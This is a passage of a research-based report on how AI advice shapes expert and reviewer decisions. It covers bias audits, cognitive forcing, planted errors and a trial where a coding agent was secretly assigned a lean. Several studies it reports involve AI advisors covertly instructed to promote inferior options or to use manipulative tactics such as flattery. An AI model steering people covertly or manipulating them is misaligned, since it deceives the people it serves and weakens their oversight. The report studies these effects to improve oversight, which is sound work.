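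If the county had followed the tool alone, the screen-in rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations. Unlike the participants in the hiring experiment, they had information that the tool lacked, including what the caller had just told them. They also used the same tool every day and could learn where it tended to go wrong.

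This finding conflicts less with the experiments than it appears to, because Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. By that comparison, even Wilson and colleagues' participants slightly reduced the most severe bias, from 100% to 90%. The experiments also compared people who had biased advice with people who had no advice, and found that the advice made decisions less fair. We can't tell from the Allegheny figures whether the workers' gap would have been smaller or larger without the tool.

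A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved. Workers could have reduced it by correctly rejecting false alarms about Black families or by overlooking children in danger. It is hard to tell from the records which happened, because what the county learns about a family depends partly on whether it investigates.

### When the explanation shows a proxy

Removing race or gender from a model's inputs doesn't prevent discrimination, because other features can serve as proxies. Suppose a lender's model doesn't use applicants' gender but deducts 10 points from anyone who attended one of five colleges. If 20% of female applicants and 1% of male applicants went to those colleges, women lose an average of 1.9 points more than men. An explanation might accurately list the college as a reason for a low score, but it wouldn't show the loan officer anything about gender.

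Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared models that used a protected attribute directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people notice the direct bias but not the proxy bias. In both cases, people who saw explanations also tended to agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling people about the proxy bias and the proxy's link to the protected attribute helped them recognize unfairness and make fairer decisions, but someone has to discover both before reviewers can be told.

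*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) found that the words an explanation highlights can change which recommendations people reject. Participants inferred people's occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. When the explanation highlighted words irrelevant to the job and clearly associated with gender, participants overrode more of the recommendations that fit gender stereotypes. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they accepted more of the AI's stereotyped errors.

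Neither kind of explanation helped participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones. The gendered words made decisions fairer by making people suspicious of a whole category of recommendations, some of which were correct. This also gives a developer an easy way to make a biased model look acceptable, which is to leave the suspicious words out of the explanation. (Explanation tools can hide discrimination even when the developer hasn't edited their output, as the disguised recidivism classifier showed.)

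Hiding a protected attribute from the reviewer involves a trade-off too. If a recruiter can't see applicants' race, she is less able to act on her own prejudice, but she also can't notice that the AI has rejected every Black applicant that week. Someone else in the organization therefore needs access to the data on race.

### Warnings, and bias that remains after the AI is gone

Reviewers may pick up a bias from an AI and keep it when they work alone. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments on whether this happens and whether warnings prevent it. Participants played clinicians and classified tissue images by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI labeled 60 samples and got 10 wrong, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. The researchers then told participants that the AI had been disconnected and had them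 classify 25 more samples alone.

In the first experiment, 175 students saw the same recommendations but received different information about the AI. The table shows their error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong.

| What students read beforehand | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
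| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |

Some of the bias seems to have remained after the AI was gone. Students who had read nothing about its accuracy then got 19% of these samples wrong, but only 3% of the mirror-image samples with 60% dark cells, which the AI had labeled correctly. However, the differences between the three groups here were not statistically significant. The first experiment is therefore better evidence that a warning reduced errors while the AI was present than that it stopped people from keeping the bias. The bias also did not clearly spread to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. The students with no information labeled 54% of these in the AI's direction, when guessing would give 50%.

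In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning about possible errors and bias in AI did reduce the bias that people kept. In the third, with 243 people, the warning again gave some protection, but people who had no AI made fewer errors than people who had the AI's help, even with the warning. Whether the AI missed disease or reported disease that wasn't there made no significant difference in either experiment.

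Warnings were unusually likely to work in these tasks because participants could see the AI's mistake by looking at the cells. The students who had no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, but they checked the picture less carefully and followed the AI more than the others did. A reminder to look could fix that. It would probably help less when a recruiter compares equally good resumes, because she can't find an error by looking more closely.

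A little evidence suggests that professionals' habits also change. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians who repeatedly saw a model's predictions seemed to adopt its criteria without intending to. A hospital that withdraws a biased model may therefore also need to examine the decisions its clinicians make afterward.

### Auditing the joint decisions

An audit of the model alone would miss both bias from selective acceptance and corrections like the Allegheny workers'. The organization has to record the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the person's group for each case. It can then calculate r, a and b for each group. In the invented fraud example, the final gap is 15 points but the AI's gap is 10. That difference would lead the auditor to check acceptance rates, and she would find that the caseworker accepts 90% of flags in group A and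 60% in group B.

Different acceptance rates can be fair, since the AI's flags may be less reliable for one group. To find out, the auditor needs to know how many accepted and rejected flags were right in each group. Investigators only learn about fraud in the claims they investigate, so she should also have them investigate a random sample of claims that the AI or the caseworker would have let through. Otherwise she may never discover an error that consistently favors one group.

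The auditor also needs cases decided without AI, preferably chosen at random, because she can't tell from records of joint decisions what people would have decided alone. Without such cases, she can tell whether reviewers narrow the model's gap, as Cheng and colleagues found they did, but not whether the model widens the reviewers' own gap, as happened in the hotline experiment.

All of this takes many cases. An organization that decides 50 cases a year from a small group can't expect to detect a 10-point gap. It would have to pool its data with other organizations or test the system on altered copies of real cases, which vendors could help with. But auditing the model alone can't show how reviewers will respond, so reviewers need to see the altered cases too.

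### An agent that leans towards one defensible answer

Bias is harder to define when competent experts could reasonably choose either option. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) begins from the usual assumption that an expert who delegates work to an AI agent still makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in the underlying paper, *Who’s Aligned to Whom*, through a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the use of statistics to work out what caused what.

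The analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, evaluating an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend either extending the program to all farms or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of roughly 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Along the way, the analysts made four choices about method, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists together with their options:

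| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Adjust for differences in levels | Compare changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |

Choices like these can determine the answer. Suppose the program leads farmers to buy more fertilizer, which raises their yield per hectare by 6% and their costs by 5%. It would be correct to report either the 6% gain, which is well above the board's threshold, or a gain of only about 1% in yield per dollar.

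For each choice and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. The analysts did not know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

Analysts chose the agent's option on 86% of the four decisions about method, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. According to Chinese coverage of the trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

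The agent's lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. It moved recommendations by 17 points (p = 0.069) and made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate (p = 0.110), but neither effect was statistically significant. With 50 people making one recommendation each, the trial could have missed a real effect of moderate size. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four leans on method correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the final recommendation mainly through analysts' earlier choices.

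The analysts seldom acknowledged the agent's influence. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, so an employer would have learned very little by asking them how much the AI had influenced their work.

The trial has several limits. Anthropic's researchers told the agent to take a side, which an ordinary agent might do less firmly. Ordinary agents do have leanings, though, and KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned lean made the same five choices in 91% of runs. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the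 first 17 participants had started.

### Is it wrong to follow a good argument?

An analyst with no opinion about yield per hectare hears a sound argument for it and agrees. People normally learn from colleagues this way, and she would naturally repeat the argument when asked for her reasons. Herdagdelen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish analysts who were persuaded from those who just went along. Following this agent may also have been sensible overall. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without the AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

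The objection is a good defense of the individual analysts. None of them chose a wrong method, so it would be a mistake to call their behavior overreliance. But an argument for one option can't show that it is better if there is an equally good argument for the other. Most of these analysts would probably have chosen the other option, and given equally sensible reasons, if the coin had landed the other way. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might disagree with it, and on 39% of decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

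The consequences are more serious for people who rely on several analyses. Suppose a ministry commissions five teams to evaluate a program, and all five recommend extending it. If they worked independently, their agreement would be good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one analyst's preferences. But if all five used the same agent and accepted its usual choices, the ministry would learn little more than it would from one team.

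Human analysts are biased too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research* (2026) discusses a project in which many teams used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The researchers' prior beliefs shifted their results through choices such as which countries and survey years to include. Two AI agents given an anti-immigration belief in their prompts showed no detectable shift, and their estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. An agent could therefore reduce the effect of an analyst's politics on her results. But when human teams have different biases, their disagreement shows readers that the answer depends on the method. If every team used the same default, that would remove the bias but also this evidence that the method matters.

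A deliberately biased advisor might be just as hard to detect. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for personal decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Consulting an AI that had been secretly instructed to promote an inferior option multiplied the odds of preferring that option by roughly 5 to 8. In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of people called a neutral advisor helpful, compared with 86.8% for one version of the biased advisor and 78.9% for a version that also used established influence tactics. Users' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an AI's advice is unbiased.

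Before signing an analysis, Turner, a data scientist, wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under different choices. Four choices with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and once an agent has written the code for one, it can probably run the rest in minutes. If 15 of them clear the board's threshold, the agent's bias hardly matters. If only eight do, the cooperative has to decide whether it cares more about yield per hectare or yield per dollar, and an analyst can't make that decision by checking the code.

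## Which interface and workflow designs make checking work?

A hospital could try to prevent overreliance by teaching doctors how AI systems go wrong. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. Half of them got the model's own recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

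Physicians offered the unaltered ChatGPT recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). This probably understates the harm from bad advice, because three of the second group's six cases came with sound advice and, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound advice, it scored about 28 points lower on the other three.

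*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group. The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the gap could have arisen because the second group missed out on good advice, not because bad advice harmed it. But the course clearly didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice, so many researchers try to change what happens at the moment of decision instead.

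### Experience and fading skill

The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that experience only partly protects experts from being misled by AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

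Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the subject of their word puzzles were better at telling real themes from false ones, but didn't require more evidence before saying yes. They conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices to the influence of a recommendation. (Their experts were well-informed members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professionals.)

Experts may also fail to notice the influence. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. The prices swayed real estate agents' valuations as much as students', but the agents largely denied it. Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial likewise did not credit the AI agent whose arguments they repeated.

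*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence on the other side. In this trial in ordinary clinics, software could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake in those assessments.

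Experts' own skills may also fade when they work with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark suspected growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before and 22.4% after. The study wasn't randomized, so different patients or a change of season could explain the drop. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, the doctors have become worse at finding growths the AI misses.

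### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

People who see a suggestion first tend to adjust too little from it, which psychologists call anchoring. An expert who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two and look again where they differ. Requiring this first answer is a form of cognitive forcing.

In the best-known test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested substitutions and was right for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

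Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs. They either chose first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
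| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but left overall accuracy about the same, and workers still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that workers found the right ingredient in about 72% of the meals the AI got right when they saw the suggestion immediately, and 67% with forcing. That difference could be due to chance, but it could also mean that forcing made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

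Workers rated the forcing designs as more complex but liked them only slightly less on average, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. However, people who liked or trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily pick a dangerous one.

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. On the easier step of finding the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so whether forcing helps one group more depends on the measure. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted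 Decision-Making* explores the idea of software that adapts its support to each person, and treats need for cognition as an important difference between people.

Professionals also seem to judge more independently when they form their own view before seeing an AI's advice. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes a study in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis of an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice found the AI less helpful than those who saw the X-ray and the advice together. They also agreed with the AI less often, which is an improvement only when the AI is wrong.

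An expert who records her own answer before seeing the AI's can become anchored to that answer. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations matched their own judgment. If the expert and the AI make the same mistake, recording her answer first may only make her more confident in it.

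### Physicians and an AI that gradually failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested judging first under harder conditions in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96%, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had malfunctioned.

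Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave their own classification first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. All participants could replay a recording as often as they liked.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The group that judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall, and in the last block it scored 52%, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so the physicians who judged first still agreed with it 48% of the time in that block.

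With 24 people in each group and scores that varied widely, the 12.5-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be due to chance and doesn't establish that judging first made things worse. But given the gap and its standard error, any large benefit from judging first in that block is very unlikely.

The group that judged first gave initial answers that stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings hadn't become harder. But the group's confidence in those answers fell. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterward that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system.

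Forcing also failed in an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, summarized in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with a biased AI. None of three forcing designs reduced the effect of the AI's bias, and people low in need for cognition got the least protection.

### Delayed and partial answers

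A delay gives the expert time to form a hypothesis, even if nobody asks her to write it down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, a 30-second wait worked about as well as asking people to record a first answer. But the wait is just as long on easy cases as on hard ones, and over 60 cases a day it adds up to half an hour. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) starts with emergency doctors, who need help that makes them faster as well as more accurate.

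Software can also show part of an explanation and leave the expert to complete it. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone got a suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people followed fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and the fewest with a full one.

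That is probably because the tasks were easy to check. A full path through a network reveals a wrong turn, as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments, so hiding half of it also hides evidence. Partial explanations may help more when a full explanation is persuasive but can't be checked, but de Jong and colleagues didn't test that case.

*Who Does What?* cites work in which forcing steps made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians, who start to dismiss warnings when they see too many. If every discharge summary comes with a box to tick, staff will learn to tick it without checking the summary.

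### Evidence for and against each option

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he calls evaluative AI, in which the software makes no recommendation. A dermatologist who suspects melanoma would ask the software which features of the lesion count for and against it, and could then ask the same about a harmless mole. She chooses which possibilities to consider and has no answer to anchor on. An evaluative version of the agent in Anthropic's trial would have had to present the case for both methods.

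Benk and Miller's word-puzzle experiment is a test of this idea. It relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, and F is the share of false themes that she accepts. Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means she is better at telling real themes from false ones. A lower c means she needs less evidence to accept a theme.

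Suppose a forensic analyst comparing fingerprints accepts 69% of the true matches and 31% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of 1 and a c of 0. With an AI's recommendations, she accepts 84% of the true matches and 50% of the false ones. Her d′ is still 1, but her c has fallen to −0.5. If half the pairs are true matches, her accuracy barely changes, from 69% to 67%, but she now wrongly identifies 50 out of every 100 innocent people instead of 31.

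In the experiment, a recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore the evidence without a recommendation, c shifted by only 0.09, which could be due to chance. When they had both a recommendation and tools to explore alternatives, c fell by 0.21. Adding an "explore the evidence" panel to an existing recommendation would therefore not serve the purpose of Miller's proposal.

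People with the evaluative design took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate. It also isn't clear that the lower threshold for saying yes was worse. People without AI were very reluctant to say yes, so the recommendations moved them towards a more balanced threshold. A police force, which should worry more about false accusations than missed matches, has a better reason to spend the extra 20 seconds than a company that screens for defective parts.

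Withholding an AI's conclusion can also lead people to disregard its output. The descriptive flags that Adam and colleagues tested did not pass on the AI's bias, largely because people ignored them.

### Questions, warnings and traffic lights

When an AI detects a gap in an argument, the software can present it as a statement or a question. Suppose a reader is checking a report's claim that a new law cut crime because crime fell afterward. The software could display the question "Was crime already falling before the law?" The reader then has to supply the missing step herself, and she may notice that she can't. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged claims better with questions like this than with explanations or no feedback. When an AI drafts a document, the software could show the reviewer questions about the AI's plan before showing the draft, since a reviewer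 who sees only the finished text may never think about what the plan left out.

Requiring more effort from users doesn't always protect them better. In an experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics, such as flattery and promoting a brand. People without protection followed 71.7% of its slanted recommendations. When a second AI monitored the conversation and displayed a warning at the moment of manipulation, they followed 53.7%. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from either of the other rates.

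The written reply didn't clearly help, but with 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that it did harm. The warnings changed what people chose without making them better at identifying manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

The most encouraging result with physicians comes from a nudge, which changes how a choice appears but leaves every option open. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, yellow or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

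The light was more than a nudge to be careful. Its rating was the average of assessments by three language models from other families, so it also gave physicians new evidence about each case. The trial can't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the nudge. The light may also work less well on ordinary mistakes, because the researchers inserted the errors in the trial themselves. Other models can probably spot an inserted error more easily than one that ChatGPT makes by itself, which they may share. If all four models misread a rare disease in the same way, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

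### Planted errors and feedback

A reviewer who sees 200 good outputs in a row has little reason to expect a bad one. An organization can slip outputs with known errors into her queue and tell her afterward which ones she missed. Airport security does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary luggage. Planted errors keep the reviewer alert, give her feedback she seldom gets from real work, and let her employer measure how many errors she catches.

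Suppose a law firm plants 50 errors over three months and a reviewer finds 30. The firm can estimate that she catches 60% of such errors, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 74%. It can then use that estimate to calculate which clauses are worth checking.

The main difficulty is making the planted errors realistic. If the firm plants misspelled names but the AI's real mistake is leaving out exceptions, the reviewer will get good at finding the wrong kind of error. The best source of realistic errors is the AI's own past mistakes, once somebody has found them. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and the firm must remove every one before a document goes out. A hospital would be wise to plant them in practice cases rather than live patient records.

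The evidence for this design in AI-assisted work is thin. Educators have started to use similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes one for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with practice cases and a chatbot. The Pakistani physicians' results are a reason to be cautious about one-time training before the real work starts. Repeated feedback on reviewers' own misses could work better, but nobody seems to have compared the two in a trial.

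### Independent second readers

If two readers each catch 60% of errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. The double reading of mammograms, which the MASAI trial cut back, works on this principle. Double reading takes up a second reader's time, and somebody has to settle the disagreements.

The gain from a second reader depends on independence, which the two readers lose if they look at the same AI output first. Among the cancers that the AI missed in the British eye-tracking study, a typical reader missed 29% without AI and 61% with it. As a rough estimate, if two readers' misses were unrelated, both would overlook about 8% of these cancers without AI and about 37% with it. Showing both readers the AI output could therefore undo most of the benefit of having two.

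A hospital can avoid this by having one reader work without the AI and hiding each reader's answer from the other until both have finished. Using several AIs as the extra readers raises the same problem, since they may make the same mistakes, and it is hard to contradict them when they all agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) treats this pressure to conform as something designers must weigh against the accuracy that extra AIs add.

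### Why the results conflict

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance among online workers who judged meals, but did not protect physicians who judged heart sounds. One reason may be what people do once they disagree with the AI. In a case with two possible answers where the AI is wrong,

share right in the end = (share right at first) × (share of those who keep their answer)

When the AI is wrong and there are only two possible answers, a doctor who was also wrong at first already agrees with it and has no reason to change. Suppose 80% of doctors are right at first. If 90% of those doctors keep their answer after seeing the AI's, 72% of all the doctors will be right in the end, but if only 65% keep it, 52% will be. Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer can tell when they disagree with it, but they still have to decide which answer is wrong.

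The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' study seem to have blamed themselves. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because of its advertised 96% accuracy. They also seem to have had no feedback showing that their first answers were still good.

How easily a person can settle the disagreement depends on the task. Someone who sees rice on the plate can be sure the AI overlooked it. A doctor who thinks she heard a faint murmur can replay the recording, but may be no surer afterward. In psychiatric risk assessment there is nothing to replay, because nobody can yet know whether the patient will become violent. Forcing gives the expert more time with the same evidence, which helps only if that evidence is enough to settle the question. The traffic light worked with physicians, probably because it added to the evidence.

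A gradual failure is harder to notice than an occasional error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't recognized how poorly it performed because each of them saw its alerts one patient at a time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers can detect such failures more easily than a busy physician, since they can monitor results across many patients.

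The physicians in the heart-sound study could take as long as they wanted, so lack of time doesn't explain the result. But time pressure would probably make any of these designs less effective in a clinic. *If I Had All the Time in the World* covers ophthalmologists' views on remedies for anchoring, and its title suggests that busy doctors feel they don't have time for them.

### A simulation of colleagues who stop checking

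All of these experiments study people one at a time, but at work people see whether their colleagues check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explores this with a computer simulation of 400 workers. In each of 100 rounds, the workers choose whether to do a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or accept it after checking. They learn from the results, and the more often their neighbors accept answers unchecked, the more attractive that choice becomes.

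The table shows the results for hard tasks with a poor AI. Regret is the average value workers lost by not making the best available choice.

| Simulated workplace | Share of choices that were checks | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Workers see colleagues accept answers unchecked | 4% | 0.22 |
| The same, but checking costs a quarter as much | 12% | 0.24 |
| The same, but the influence of unchecked use is 40% weaker | 17% | 0.20 |
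| Workers also see colleagues checking | 100% | 0.07 |

Cheaper checking tripled the amount of checking, but regret rose slightly, probably because the best choice had improved and most workers still didn't make it.

The recovery in the last row depends on Biswas's assumptions that seeing colleagues check makes checking more attractive, and that this influence is more than three times as strong as that of unchecked use. With a weaker influence, the recovery was only partial. A manager therefore can't use the simulation to predict how well visible checking would work. An inexpensive way to find out would be an experiment in which some teams' software displays who opened the sources behind each approved document and other teams' software doesn't.

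### Testing a design before using it

A team can compare designs by measuring how often people follow right advice and how often they override wrong advice, two of the measures that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) uses. For example, a hospital could compare its present interface with one that makes doctors judge each case before they see the AI's advice.

| | AI's answer shown immediately | Doctor judges first |
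|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 95% | 90% |
| Overrides wrong advice | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy in a test where half the advice is wrong | 62.5% | 70% |
| Accuracy at work, where 5% of the advice is wrong | 91.8% | 88% |

Having doctors judge a case before they see the AI's answer works better in the test but worse at work, because the test contains far more AI errors for them to catch. In 2,000 real cases, judging first would stop 20 more of the AI's errors but reject 95 more of its right answers. That is worthwhile only if a missed error does nearly five times as much harm as a rejected right answer. Most of the experiments on forcing used AIs that were wrong at least a quarter of the time, so their results may overstate its benefits.

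Experts can also rely on AI too little. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians scored 76% on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. An interface designed only to make those physicians more skeptical might have lowered their scores.

The team also needs to know what its experts would have decided without the AI. Many experiments measure this by recording a first answer before showing the advice, as *More Isn't Always Better* and *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) do. But asking for a first answer is itself a forcing design, so this method can't show how people behave with an ordinary interface.

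*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often doctors make the same mistake as an AI even when they can't see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced running suggestions in every consultation, but the software showed them in some and hid them in others, chosen at random. When the AI was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who couldn't see it did so in 38.8%, because the cases themselves were misleading. The difference could be due to chance, but without the hidden suggestions for comparison, a reader might have attributed the whole 55.8% to the AI.

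With the copilot, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations, up from 62.3% without it, and consultations took 10.7% longer. A team should also measure time, and should test its experts under the time limits they face at work.

Assigning designs case by case also lets a small team collect enough data. If a new design raises the share of wrong advice that experts override from 30% to 50%, the team needs about 93 wrong outputs per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It needs somewhat more because the same experts judge many of the outputs. If half the advice is wrong, ten experts could judge enough wrong outputs in about 40 cases each, but experts who see that many errors will become suspicious. At a more realistic error rate of 10%, each would need to judge nearly 190 cases.

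Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards of success: the expert and AI together must do better than the AI alone, or they must do no worse than the expert alone. The team should pick one before it sees the results. The physicians in the study missed the first standard when the AI was working well and the second when it was failing. A test should therefore include a period in which the AI gets gradually worse, to find out whether anyone notices.

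People may also answer a question thoughtfully in the first week but click through it without thinking by the sixth. The team should repeat the test after a few months and include some cases without the AI to see whether its experts can still do the work themselves.

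## Can AI help experts check work they could not check alone?

A better interface helps a reviewer who has the time to look at the work and the skill to judge it. But AI now produces more code, text and analysis than experts can read, and some of it is too difficult for the people who have to approve it. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, meaning the supervision of AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. One approach is to train other models to help check the work.

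### What happened to review when output doubled

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer doubled in the tenth month. By then the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

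The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
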